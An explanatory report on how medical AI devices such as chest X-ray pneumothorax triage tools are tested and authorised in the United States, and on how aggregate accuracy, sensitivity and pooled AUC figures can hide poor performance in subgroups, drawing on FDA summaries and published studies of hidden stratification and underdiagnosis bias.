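# Subgroup performance reporting in the approval and purchase of medical AI

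## How medical AI is tested, authorised and bought

Medical AI is software that takes in data about a patient, most often a scan, and returns a finding, a score or a warning for a clinician to act on. In the United States, software meant to diagnose or treat disease generally counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI devices before a company may sell them. The company supports its application with test results, usually led by the aggregate accuracy, which is performance on any metric computed over all test patients. A high aggregate figure can hide poor results for one form of a disease, one group of patients or one make of scanner. Whether anyone should demand separate results for such groups depends partly on how companies test these products, how the FDA authorises them and what a hospital knows when it buys. This section uses one chest X-ray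 tool as its main example.

### A chest X-ray tool and its test

In August 2023 the FDA cleared qXR-PTX-PE, a triage program from the Mumbai company Qure.ai. Its indications for use (the conditions, patients and settings for which the FDA authorises a device) cover pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and pleural effusion, which is fluid in the same space, on frontal chest X-rays of adults. When the program detects signs of either condition, it flags the scan in the hospital's image archive so that a radiologist can read it sooner. It does not mark a location on the image, and scans without a flag stay in the ordinary queue for a radiologist to read. If everyone uses the tool as intended, a patient whose condition it misses waits longer than one whose scan it flags, but a radiologist still makes the diagnosis.

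Qure.ai trained the program mainly on scans from India (74%) and the European Union (20%), with under 4% from the United States. For the pneumothorax test, it gathered 613 existing scans from American hospitals that had supplied no training data. Three thoracic radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience, decided which of these patients had a pneumothorax. Their decisions formed the reference standard, against which testers compare the software's results. Such a standard has errors of its own. If the radiologists had only the X-ray, they would classify a scan as showing no pneumothorax when the pocket of air was too faint for them to see, and the software would be marked correct for missing it.

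The results fit in a small table of counts.

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 15 | 205 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 397 | 408 |
| Total | 201 | 412 | 613 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with pneumothorax whom the device flags, which was 190 of 201 (94.5%). Specificity is the share of patients without pneumothorax whom it clears, which was 397 of 412 (96.4%). Patients without pneumothorax were not necessarily healthy, since the test set also included scans with scarring, emphysema and implanted hardware.

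Both figures depend on the operating point, the score threshold above which the device flags a patient. With a lower threshold, the tool would catch some of the 11 patients it missed but also flag more healthy ones. A third measure, the AUC ("area under the curve"), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random diseased patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. The test set contains 201 × 412 = 82,812 such pairs, and Qure.ai's AUC of 98.94% means that the software ranked all but about 880 of them correctly. The AUC is useful for comparing products, but a hospital runs the tool at one threshold, and the AUC alone does not show how many patients the tool will miss at that threshold.

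Testing the tool on another 201 patients with pneumothorax would have produced a slightly different sensitivity. Testers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the test many times with new patients and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity. For the sensitivity of 94.5%, the interval runs from 90.4% to 97.2%, so the tool may miss anywhere from about one in 36 patients with pneumothorax to about one in ten.

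A third of the test scans showed a pneumothorax, probably a far higher proportion than a radiology department sees in a normal week. Milvue trained a similar tool, SmartChest, on an unfiltered stream of scans from four French institutions. According to the FDA's public summary of the evidence for SmartChest, 713 of those 9,560 images (about 7.5%) showed a pneumothorax. If 1,000 patients had the condition at that rate, Qure.ai's tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity as in its test, would flag 71 of the 75 patients with a pneumothorax and 34 of the 925 without. Roughly one flag in three would be false, compared with 15 in 205 in the test.

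### Standalone tests, reader studies and trials

Qure.ai's test was standalone, meaning that the software ran by itself on stored scans and did not affect what any doctor or patient did. Other makers of such tools have tested on similar numbers of cases. Milvue used 300 for each condition, and RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology regulation, lists a test of 619 cases for a pneumothorax tool called BriefCase.

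In a reader study, doctors interpret the same cases with and without the software, and researchers compare the readings. Unlike a standalone test, this shows whether doctors follow good advice and resist bad advice. A prospective trial enrols patients as they arrive and follows what happens to them. The strongest designs randomly assign patients to care with or without the software.

Makers of triage tools have a reason to run only a standalone test. The consultancy Innolitics, summarising the FDA file on ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax, explains that the study measured the algorithm alone because the product only notifies and works in parallel with the normal reading of the scan. That is reasonable, but the benefit of a flag is a shorter wait, and the wait depends on who is watching the worklist. Qure.ai measured an average of 10 seconds from software to worklist, which covers only the part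 of the delay that involves no people.

Prospective evidence is scarce for AI devices in general. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only three of those 34 had trials that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, found that somewhat fewer than 20% of 1,016 devices cited prospective validation data. Both figures can be right, because a company can collect scans prospectively for a test without registering a trial or following any patient's care. On either count, subgroup results for most devices would have to come from stored scans.

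### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines how it reviews them. Most AI devices fall into class II, moderate risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). These usually take the 510(k) route, in which the company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. Under the FDA's test, as described in IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), both products must be meant for the same use. If the new one works differently from the predicate, the change must not raise different questions about whether it is safe and effective.

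A novel device has no predicate, so if its risk is low or moderate, its maker can file a De Novo request. If the FDA grants the request, the device becomes a predicate for later ones. Class III devices, which have the highest risk, need premarket approval. To get it, the company must produce clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

The triage tools show how a De Novo decision allows later products to be cleared by comparison with earlier ones. In February 2018 the FDA classified the first such tool as class II, and the FDA (2020) later added the new device type, "radiological computer aided triage and notification", to its regulations. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, a chest X-ray tool of this type, was then the predicate for products from both Qure.ai and Milvue. Qure.ai compared its product with Lunit's feature by feature and set its AUC of 98.9% for pneumothorax beside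 Lunit's 96.3%. Lunit's figure appears to come from its own earlier test on different patients, so some of the gap may reflect easier or harder cases. Comparing overall figures also cannot reveal a weakness that both products share, such as poor detection of small pneumothoraces.

Companies have good reason to look for a predicate. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* reports a median clearance time of 170.5 days for a traditional 510(k), while the quarter's two De Novo requests took 328 and 485 days. In October 2025, an industry petition sought to exempt several kinds of radiology software, including triage tools, from part of the 510(k) requirement. The FDA refused in April 2026, and Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists variable device performance and the limits of monitoring after sale among the agency's reasons. The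 FDA can therefore still ask for more detailed results when it reviews devices before sale.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, by IntuitionLabs' count. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives a similar total. IntuitionLabs attributes 1,553 of the entries to the 510(k) route, 40 to De Novo and 21 to premarket approval. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) breaks down by specialty the 1,430 devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, including 331 authorised that year. Radiology accounted for 1,094 of the 1,430, cardiovascular medicine for 136 and neurology for 65.

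These totals are approximate. The FDA finds devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so it misses some, and it counts a new version of an old product again if that version needed its own authorisation. The 510(k) route also covers newer technology. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency used this route to clear a chest X-ray detector that DeepHealth had built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

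### Subgroups and what to do with them

A subgroup is any defined part of the test population. A subclass, such as patients with a small pneumothorax, is defined by the form of the condition. A demographic subgroup, such as women over 85, is defined by patient characteristics. A technical subgroup, such as scans from one manufacturer's X-ray machine, is defined by how the hospital collected the data. Each patient belongs to all three kinds of subgroup at once, so their effects can be hard to separate. For example, staff often use a portable machine at the bedside to X-ray patients who are too ill to stand, so a poor result for portable machines may reflect poor performance on very sick patients.

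Some subgroups are also easier for a tester to identify than others. Age, sex and machine maker often come with the image file, but someone has to look at each scan to record the size of a pneumothorax. If nobody does, a large performance gap between subgroups can go unnoticed, a problem that researchers call hidden stratification.

Qure.ai published an AUC for men (98.7%), for women (99.3%) and for four age bands (all above 98.6%). It gathered scans from several manufacturers' X-ray machines and four regions of the country, but the public summary gives no results by manufacturer, region or size of pneumothorax. It also gives no sensitivity for any subgroup, so a reader cannot tell whether the single operating point works equally well for men and women. Milvue's summary gives the make-up of its pneumothorax test set (167 men and 133 women, 49 cases from rural sites and 251 from urban ones)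 but no results for any of these groups.

It would be wrong to conclude that Milvue never looked. People who argue about "subgroup reporting" may have any of four acts in mind:

- analysing the test results by subgroup;
- giving those results to the regulator;
- publishing them;
- requiring a minimum result in each subgroup.

A company can analyse subgroup performance and keep the results to itself, or send them to the FDA without the public seeing them. Carey notes in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the information the agency releases omits most of what companies submit. Audits that count subgroup results in public summaries therefore measure only what is published. For triage software, the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* requires the labelling, the information that accompanies the product,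 to summarise analyses by relevant factors "such as lesion and organ characteristics, disease stages, and imaging equipment". Buyers may therefore find results there that are missing from the public summary, though the rule sets no minimum result for any of these groups.

Requiring a minimum performance in each subgroup is much stricter than requiring disclosure, and Qure.ai's results illustrate the problems it can cause. The company's criterion for success was an AUC above 95% across all 613 scans together. The patient's sex was not recorded for 37 of them, and the AUC for those scans was 92.5%. Had the FDA applied the criterion to every group, the product would have failed on those 37 scans, although the confidence interval runs from 85% to 100% and the group exists only because of a gap in the records. Anyone who writes such a rule has to decide which groups count, and whether the estimate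 or the lower end of its interval must exceed the minimum.

Clearance allowed Qure.ai to sell its tool but did not require any hospital to buy it. A hospital can read the public summary and the labelling, ask the company for further results, and test the device on its own patients, which is called local validation. Lee and Youn list local validation, continued monitoring and clear responsibility for procurement among the capabilities that specialties new to AI have yet to build. Unlike the FDA, a hospital knows which X-ray machines it owns and who its patients are. But the FDA can make the same demand of every manufacturer at once, whereas a small hospital's request may go unanswered.

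The regulator must decide whether to require results for each important subgroup as a condition of authorisation, and the hospital must decide whether to require them as a condition of purchase. Each must also choose among the four acts, and they may choose differently. The FDA's choice is still open. Its guidance on AI devices has been in draft since January 2025, and Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

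## What an average score can hide

A device's overall sensitivity is a weighted average of its sensitivities for the different subclasses of the disease. Multiply the sensitivity for each subclass by that subclass's share of the diseased patients, and the products add up to the overall figure:

overall sensitivity = (share₁ × sensitivity₁) + (share₂ × sensitivity₂) + …

Many combinations of subclass results give the same total, so a buyer who knows only the total cannot work back to the parts.

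### Two devices and a rare cancer

In a hypothetical test, two devices each examine the same 1,000 patients with cancer, of whom 900 have a common type and 100 have a rare, aggressive one.

| | Common type flagged (of 900) | Rare type flagged (of 100) | All flagged (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First device | 864 (96%) | 40 (40%) | 904 (90.4%) |
| Second device | 810 (90%) | 88 (88%) | 898 (89.8%) |

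The first device has the higher overall sensitivity, but it misses 60 of the 100 aggressive cancers, while the second misses 12. Common cancers make up nine-tenths of all the cancers, so the first device's 6-point lead on them outweighs its 48-point deficit on the rare, aggressive type.

The better device for a hospital depends on how much harm each kind of miss does. The first device finds 54 more common cancers than the second but 48 fewer aggressive ones. If missing an aggressive cancer does more than 1.125 times (54 divided by 48) the harm of missing a common one, the second device is better. The ratio is probably well above that for a cancer that kills quickly.

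Ordinary training tends to produce devices like the first. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Hidden Stratification*, explain that developers usually train a model to do well on average, and errors on a rare subclass barely change the average. In their simplest example, the model separates two classes with a line that puts the large subclasses on the correct sides and the small ones on the wrong sides. A different line would have classified the worst-off subclass more accurately but lowered average accuracy somewhat.

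### How low a subclass can fall

An overall figure limits how bad a subclass result can be. If the overall sensitivity is A and the subclass makes up a share s of diseased patients, the lowest possible sensitivity in the subclass is (A − (1 − s))/s, or zero if that number is negative. This minimum occurs when the device catches every diseased patient outside the subclass. At A = 95% and s = 5% the minimum is zero, so a device could miss every diseased patient in the subclass and still score 95% overall. If the subclass makes up half of diseased patients, the minimum is 90%.

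Qure.ai's triage tool missed 11 of the 201 patients with pneumothorax in its test. If only 11 of the 201 had a small pneumothorax, the tool could have missed all of them. If 50 did, it must have caught at least 39 (78%). Nothing in the published results suggests that all the misses were small pneumothoraces, but small ones were likely missed more often because small pockets of air are harder to see.

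Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, study a more general version of the problem. They look for the worst average performance in any subpopulation that makes up at least a chosen share of all patients. If that share is 20%, the result is the average performance over the fifth of patients with the highest expected error, given characteristics such as age and race. The simple floor is the most pessimistic case because it allows a subgroup to consist of exactly the patients the device gets wrong, while real groups usually include many it gets right.

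Li and colleagues also look for the smallest share of patients a subclass can have for the overall score to guarantee acceptable performance in it. If a hospital wants at least 80% sensitivity from Qure.ai's tool in every subclass, the overall figure guarantees this only for subclasses with at least 55 of the 201 patients, or 27%. All 11 misses could fall in one subclass, and 11 is 20% of 55. For smaller subclasses, the hospital needs the subclass result itself.

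Gaps between subgroups can be wide in real data. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Its overall sensitivity was 47%, but sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across groups they formed from recorded information such as sex, race and type of image. When an algorithm instead sorted the images into 15 clusters, sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98%. In the cluster at 98%, the model flagged almost everyone, so its specificity was 2%. The algorithm used the model's predictions to form the clusters, which makes such extremes more likely.

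### A different hospital, a different case mix

The average weights each subgroup by its share of the test set, but a hospital's case mix, the proportions of the subgroups among its own patients, may be different. Suppose the rare cancer makes up 40% of cases at a specialist centre that takes referrals from other hospitals. The first device's sensitivity there would be 0.6 × 96% + 0.4 × 40% = 73.6%, down from 90.4%. The second device's sensitivity would barely change, at 89.2%.

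The two devices have the same overall sensitivity when the rare type makes up one in nine cases, or 11.1%. It made up 10% of the original test set. If the testers had happened to recruit 12%, they would have reported the opposite ranking. A hospital can quickly repeat this calculation for its own case mix if it knows the sensitivity for each subclass, but not if it has only the overall figure.

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, report results for the cervical smear test in 1,781 women. The test caught 70% of the 70 women with disease who came for routine screening and 93% of the 285 with disease who came to a referral clinic. The pooled figure is about 88%. A screening programme that relied on it would expect to miss 12% of women with disease but would actually miss 30%. Some of the gap between the two groups arose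 because the people reading the slides knew the patients' histories. When pathologists reread the slides without that knowledge, the test caught 75% of cases in the screening group and 89% in the referral group.

Reweighting assumes that the sensitivity for each subclass is the same at every hospital, which is often only roughly true. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) that tests most often misclassify patients close to the line between sick and healthy, so results depend on how many such patients a setting has. In their hypothetical example, a family doctor reads two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. The first compared hospital patients who had clear infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. The second tested the general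 population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If a tenth of the doctor's patients have an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first report and 50% by the second. For the same reason, a sensitivity for "small pneumothorax" applies at a new hospital only if the small pneumothoraces there resemble those in the original test.

Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom a device classifies correctly, can also mislead because it averages over sick and healthy patients. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) describes a test with a fixed sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%. As the disease becomes rarer, accuracy rises from 85% towards 90%, though the test has not improved. The heart model of Bissoto and colleagues had an accuracy of 87% but caught fewer than half of the enlarged hearts. Its results imply that roughly 15%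 of the images showed the condition, so software that flagged nobody would have been about 85% accurate.

### How pooling distorts the AUC

Pooling different populations in one test set can distort the AUC too, even though the AUC within a single population does not change with the proportion of patients who are sick.

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 patients. The disease rate is 40% at the first and 10% at the second. The software recognises only which hospital an image came from, and it gives every patient at the first hospital the same high score and every patient at the second the same low one. Inside either hospital all scores are equal, so the AUC is 0.50, no better than tossing a coin. In the pooled set, however, 400 of the 500 diseased patients come from the first hospital and 900 of the 1,500 healthy ones come from the second. If a tester draws one diseased and one healthy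 patient at random:

- in 48% of pairs (0.8 × 0.6), the diseased patient is from the first hospital and the healthy one from the second, and the software ranks them correctly;
- in 44% of pairs, both patients are from the same hospital, and a tie counts as half;
- in the other 8%, the software ranks them the wrong way round.

The pooled AUC is therefore 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. Kallus and Zhou (2019) prove in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* that, in general, a pooled AUC is a weighted sum of comparisons within each group and comparisons between groups. Here, all of the apparent skill comes from the comparisons between hospitals.

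Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, found almost the same number in real data. They pooled five collections of speech recordings in which the share of speakers with depression ranged from 11% to 52%. A score based only on which collection a speaker came from would have an AUC of 0.697. After they resampled the collections to give each the same depression rate, the AUC fell to 0.501. Ordinary models can pick up this signal, since simple classifiers identified the collection from the sound with at least 97.5% accuracy. Chest X-rays contain similar shortcuts, such as a drain already inserted to treat a pneumothorax.

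Pooling can also make a device look worse than it is. Suppose the software gives healthy patients a score of 1 and diseased patients a score of 2 on images from one make of X-ray machine, but scores of 3 and 4 on images from another. Within each make, it scores every diseased patient above every healthy one, so the AUC is 1.00. If the four groups are the same size, a quarter of the pooled pairs match a diseased patient scoring 2 with a healthy patient scoring 3, and the pooled AUC drops to 0.75. In *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009) found in simulated data from two centres that pooling overstated performance when disease rates differed between the centres and understated it when they were equal. Their remedy is to compare each diseased patient only with healthy patients from the same centre.

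Even a separate AUC for every subgroup would not show how the software performs at the single threshold a hospital uses. With a threshold of 2.5, the software in the last example would flag nobody on the first machine and everybody on the second, although its AUC on each is perfect.

A milder form of this appears to be common. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 chest X-ray classifiers and tested them on patients from two hospitals. Within each hospital, no classifier had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups. At the shared threshold, however, 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other had significantly different false alarm rates between racial groups. The typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the condition at the first hospital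 and 6 at the second. When the researchers pooled the hospitals, 40 classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUC. The mix of patients probably explains part of this, since every Hispanic patient in the test came from one hospital and most Asian patients came from the other.

These were research models, and a non-significant difference in AUC does not prove that the AUCs are equal when some groups are small. Still, the finding suggests that error rates can differ between groups even when their AUCs are similar, as in the figures Qure.ai published for men and women. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) recommends comparing groups at the cutoff people actually use.

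### Why a sound model can give unequal results

A gap between subgroups does not prove that the developer built a bad model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually perform unequally when the groups' data differ. For example, software might always give the true probability of disease and flag anyone above 50%. If half the patients in one group have a 95% probability and half have 5%, sensitivity in that group is 95%. In a group split evenly between 70% and 30%, sensitivity is only 70%, yet no other rule using the same information would make fewer errors.

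A model can perform worse on one group because that group's cases are harder. An X-ray taken from front to back magnifies the outline of the heart, which makes enlargement harder to judge. The heart model of Bissoto and colleagues had a sensitivity of 46% on those images and 59% on images taken from back to front.

Differences in severity can create a gap in sensitivity between demographic subgroups even if the software performs equally well for each subgroup at every level of severity. Suppose a tool detects 98% of large pneumothoraces and 80% of small ones, in both men and women. If 80% of men's pneumothoraces are large but only 50% of women's are, the tool's overall sensitivity is 94.4% for men and 89% for women.

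Errors in the reference standard have a similar effect. Suppose a group includes 100 patients with a disease, and a perfect device flags all of them. If experts have also labelled 10 healthy patients in the group as diseased, the device's measured sensitivity is 100/110, or 91%. In a group with correct labels, it would be 100%. Such errors can be common. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, manually checked the urgency categories in a German emergency department's records and judged about 30% of them wrong.

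Some gaps come largely from the choice of metric. Roller and colleagues also tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. On one common measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, it scored 0.61 overall and 0.45 for Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) point out in *meval* that this measure depends on how common the outcome is, so it can't fairly compare groups with different rates. Here, 9% of Black patients died, compared with 13% of all patients. The AUCs, 0.89 overall and 0.86 for Black patients, better reflect the difference in how well the model ranks patients.

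A missed pneumothorax is just as harmful when the gap between groups has an innocent cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If one group's scores are shifted, the tool may need only a new threshold for that group. If the group's images are harder to interpret, they may need a second reading by a radiologist. To separate the causes, Pfohl and colleagues suggest comparing groups after matching them on characteristics that might explain the gap. They warn that a poor model can pass this check. For example, if a model was trained on too few small pneumothoraces, matching men and women by pneumothorax size would eliminate the measured gap between them without correcting the model.

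### When the average is enough

An overall figure is enough if performance is nearly the same in every subgroup. In Elie and Coste's data, the smear test's sensitivity was 89% for women under 35 and 88% for older women, so the pooled 88% describes both. Specificity varied more, at 92% for the younger women and 87% for the older women. Checking whether results are uniform usually requires stratified validation, which means reporting performance for each chosen subgroup as well as overall. However, a very high average can rule out poor performance in a large subgroup. If overall sensitivity is 99% and a subgroup makes up half of the diseased patients, its sensitivity cannot be below 98%.

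The average is also enough if the case mix is stable and errors do equal harm in every subgroup, because only the total number of misses then matters. Under these conditions, a hospital where the rare cancer makes up 10% of cases would be right to buy the first device, which misses 96 patients per 1,000, while the second misses 102.

Missed pneumothoraces are unlikely to be equally harmful. A small one may heal without treatment, while a large one can become an emergency. A tool that misses mainly large ones could therefore be much more dangerous than a tool with the same overall sensitivity that misses mainly small ones.

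## Experiments on medical image datasets

Researchers can look for such failures by running a model on thousands of scans from public collections and sorting the results into any groups they like. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to find subclasses that a dataset's labels do not distinguish. A first version of the paper circulated in 2019, and much of the later work responds to it.

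Experts can list the subclasses in advance and label every test image. A professional body could agree on the list so that all manufacturers report on the same groups. However, the list will omit anything its writers did not think of, and the labelling takes a lot of time. Alternatively, a reviewer can look for a pattern in the model's mistakes. This is less work, but it depends on what the reviewer notices, and a rare subclass may produce too few mistakes to stand out. A third option is for an algorithm to group similar images into clusters, after which a person examines any cluster with a high error rate. Clustering needs the least expert time, but it cannot separate subclasses whose images have similar values for the numerical features the algorithm uses.

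### Photographs, hips and joints

The researchers first tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses of equal size. They trained a model using only the broad class labels and measured its accuracy in each subclass. In some broad classes, accuracy in the worst subclass was more than 30 percentage points lower than in the class as a whole. When they shuffled the subclass labels at random, the variance between subclasses fell by an average of 66%, so chance explains only a minor part of the gaps.

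The researchers also made dolphins a rare subclass by removing three-quarters of them from the training images. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%, a drop that a developer might dismiss. Wrong labels had a similar effect. When the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the mountain images, accuracy fell by 17 points on mountains and by 5 points on the broad class.

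One test used a hip fracture model from the Royal Adelaide Hospital with an AUC of 0.994. At its operating point, the model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 fractures that a radiologist had classed as subtle. Those percentages imply about 12 missed fractures in total, around seven of them cervical. The AUCs for these subclasses did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, so a tester who compared only AUCs would have missed the lower detection rates.

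A second test used MURA, a collection of X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders that radiologists had marked as normal or abnormal. The model's AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Implants made up 11% of the abnormal cases and degenerative disease 43%, so rarity cannot explain the difference. Metal is easy to see on an X-ray. The training labels were also poor for degenerative disease, because the radiologists had marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubted that the model's weaker performance on degenerative disease would hurt anyone, since the condition is rarely urgent or unexpected.

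### The chest drain

Their pneumothorax result is much more worrying. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of an existing model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The pneumothorax cases the model missed often had no chest drain. The radiologist then checked the test images for drains and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

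Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall to let the trapped air out. An X-ray that shows both a pneumothorax and a drain was therefore normally taken after the diagnosis, often to check whether the lung is expanding again. An alert about that scan is of little use because the staff already know about the pneumothorax. A triage tool can help most with patients who have no drain because nobody has noticed their pneumothorax yet.

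The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, about the same as the published figure for the model it copied. It was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. An AUC of 0.77 means the model scored an X-ray with no pneumothorax higher than one with an undrained pneumothorax nearly a quarter of the time. A drain is a conspicuous tube that appeared in most of the pneumothorax images, so a model could do well on average by detecting the tube. Reliance on drains may not fully explain the gap, though, because small untreated pneumothoraces are faint enough that radiologists commonly miss them too.

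The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. If both AUCs had used the same comparison patients, the overall AUC would have been 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, so the comparison patients probably differed. The 80% also appears to be a share of images, not patients, and a patient may have several X-rays while a drain is in place.

Clustering detected the drain problem without using drain labels. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. The same method failed on MURA, where degenerative disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other. The paper therefore treats clustering as an aid to human review and urges regulators not to certify models that nobody has tested for hidden stratification.

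### A commercial model that passed

Not every model has this weakness. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product that detects up to 124 findings on chest X-rays. Three thoracic radiologists set the reference standard, with access to each patient's earlier and later images and any CT reports. The researchers separated simple pneumothorax from tension pneumothorax, in which pressure pushes the centre of the chest to one side.

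| Subgroup | X-ray studies | Simple pneumothorax: cases | AUC | Tension pneumothorax: cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,557 | 166 | 0.981 | 49 | 0.997 |
| No chest drain | 2,277 | 65 | 0.986 | 39 | 0.998 |
| No fractures or rib removal | 2,017 | 130 | 0.979 | 45 | 0.997 |
| No air under the skin | 2,409 | 96 | 0.983 | 44 | 0.998 |
| Patient not upright | 595 | 64 | 0.968 | 19 | 0.995 |

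(The paper's text gives 162 simple cases in total, where its table has 166.)

The researchers counted a subgroup as "non-inferior" if the confidence interval for its difference from the overall AUC stayed above −0.05. All eight results passed. The largest drop was 0.013, for simple pneumothorax in patients who were lying down or half upright, and the lower end of its confidence interval was −0.030.

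A margin of 0.05 is generous for a model with an AUC of 0.981, which ranks 1.9% of pairs wrongly. At 0.931 it would rank 6.9% wrongly, more than three times as many, and could still pass. Seah and colleagues also compared each subgroup with the full test set, which makes any difference look smaller because the full set includes that subgroup. But the drain result doesn't depend on the generous margin, because the interval for simple pneumothorax without a drain ran from 0.002 below the overall AUC to 0.011 above it.

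Annalise.ai funded the study, and nine of its 11 authors were employed by or seconded to the company. One of the nine was also among the three radiologists who set the reference standard. Oakden-Rayner was also a co-author and had no interests to declare.

The study shows that chest X-ray models do not inevitably rely on drains, but it does not establish why this one avoids the problem. The authors credit the detailed training labels, which included drains, and point out that body position, the only characteristic missing from those labels, had the largest drop. However, that drop could equally be because a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down, and the study had no comparison model trained without the extra labels.

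Several questions from the earlier work also remain. The study doesn't report sensitivity at the operating point or results by pneumothorax size. The test images came from the same population as the training images, so performance at an unfamiliar hospital could be worse. The company could show that its model worked on images without drains only because the radiologists had labelled the drains and the researchers had calculated that result separately.

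### Underdiagnosis and its critics

Other research starts from demographic subgroups. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on each of three public datasets and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). The models predicted a list of diseases and a "no finding" label for images with none of them. The researchers defined underdiagnosis as giving "no finding" to a patient who had a disease. They applied the same threshold to all patients and compared underdiagnosis rates between groups.

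In the only dataset that recorded race and insurance, the models underdiagnosed women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and those on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) more often than other groups. Patients in two of these groups were often underdiagnosed even more. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. Women and younger patients also had the highest underdiagnosis rates in the Stanford dataset and the combined one. In the NIH dataset, however, the rates were highest among men and people over 80, although the rate for people over 80 was based on very few test images.

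Groups in which the models missed more disease had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that general noise would have raised both kinds of error, so the models must have been wrongly labelling these patients in particular as healthy.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* that differing disease rates could produce the same pattern. In the Stanford data, 7% of white women over 40 had no finding, compared with 15% of those under 40. Among Black women, the figures were 9% and 21%. If healthy scans are more common among young patients, a model trained on the data will tend to give them higher "no finding" scores. A single threshold for all patients will then miss more sick young patients and raise fewer false alarms in that group. Developers can correct for this by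 using a different threshold or reweighting the training data.

Wrong labels are a harder problem. In all three datasets, software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. When other researchers compared some of the Stanford labels with radiologists' own annotations, the score for "no finding" was as low as 0.76, where 1 means perfect agreement. Random errors of this kind add noise, especially in small groups, but the labels may also repeat doctors' mistakes. Suppose doctors overlook the disease in 20 of 100 sick patients in one group, and the dataset records those 20 as healthy. A model that detects all 100 will appear to have made 20 errors, while a model that copies the doctors will get a perfect score. Because the 2021 study split its data at random, its test labels would share any such bias with its training labels. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that these data could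 not show whether the models were fair.

The original authors had anticipated part of this, acknowledging that the labels might already contain doctors' biases. They argued that equal rates of underdiagnosis are desirable even when disease rates differ, because a sick patient whom the model clears is at a disadvantage either way. They also warned that separate thresholds require enough patients in every group, and that the number of thresholds grows quickly when groups overlap. This is a reasonable case for reporting the gap, but it does not show that the models treat equally sick patients differently. The direction of the gap also depends on the metric. Among the patients the models cleared, the share who were actually ill was lower for women and younger people, so the same groups fared better on that measure.

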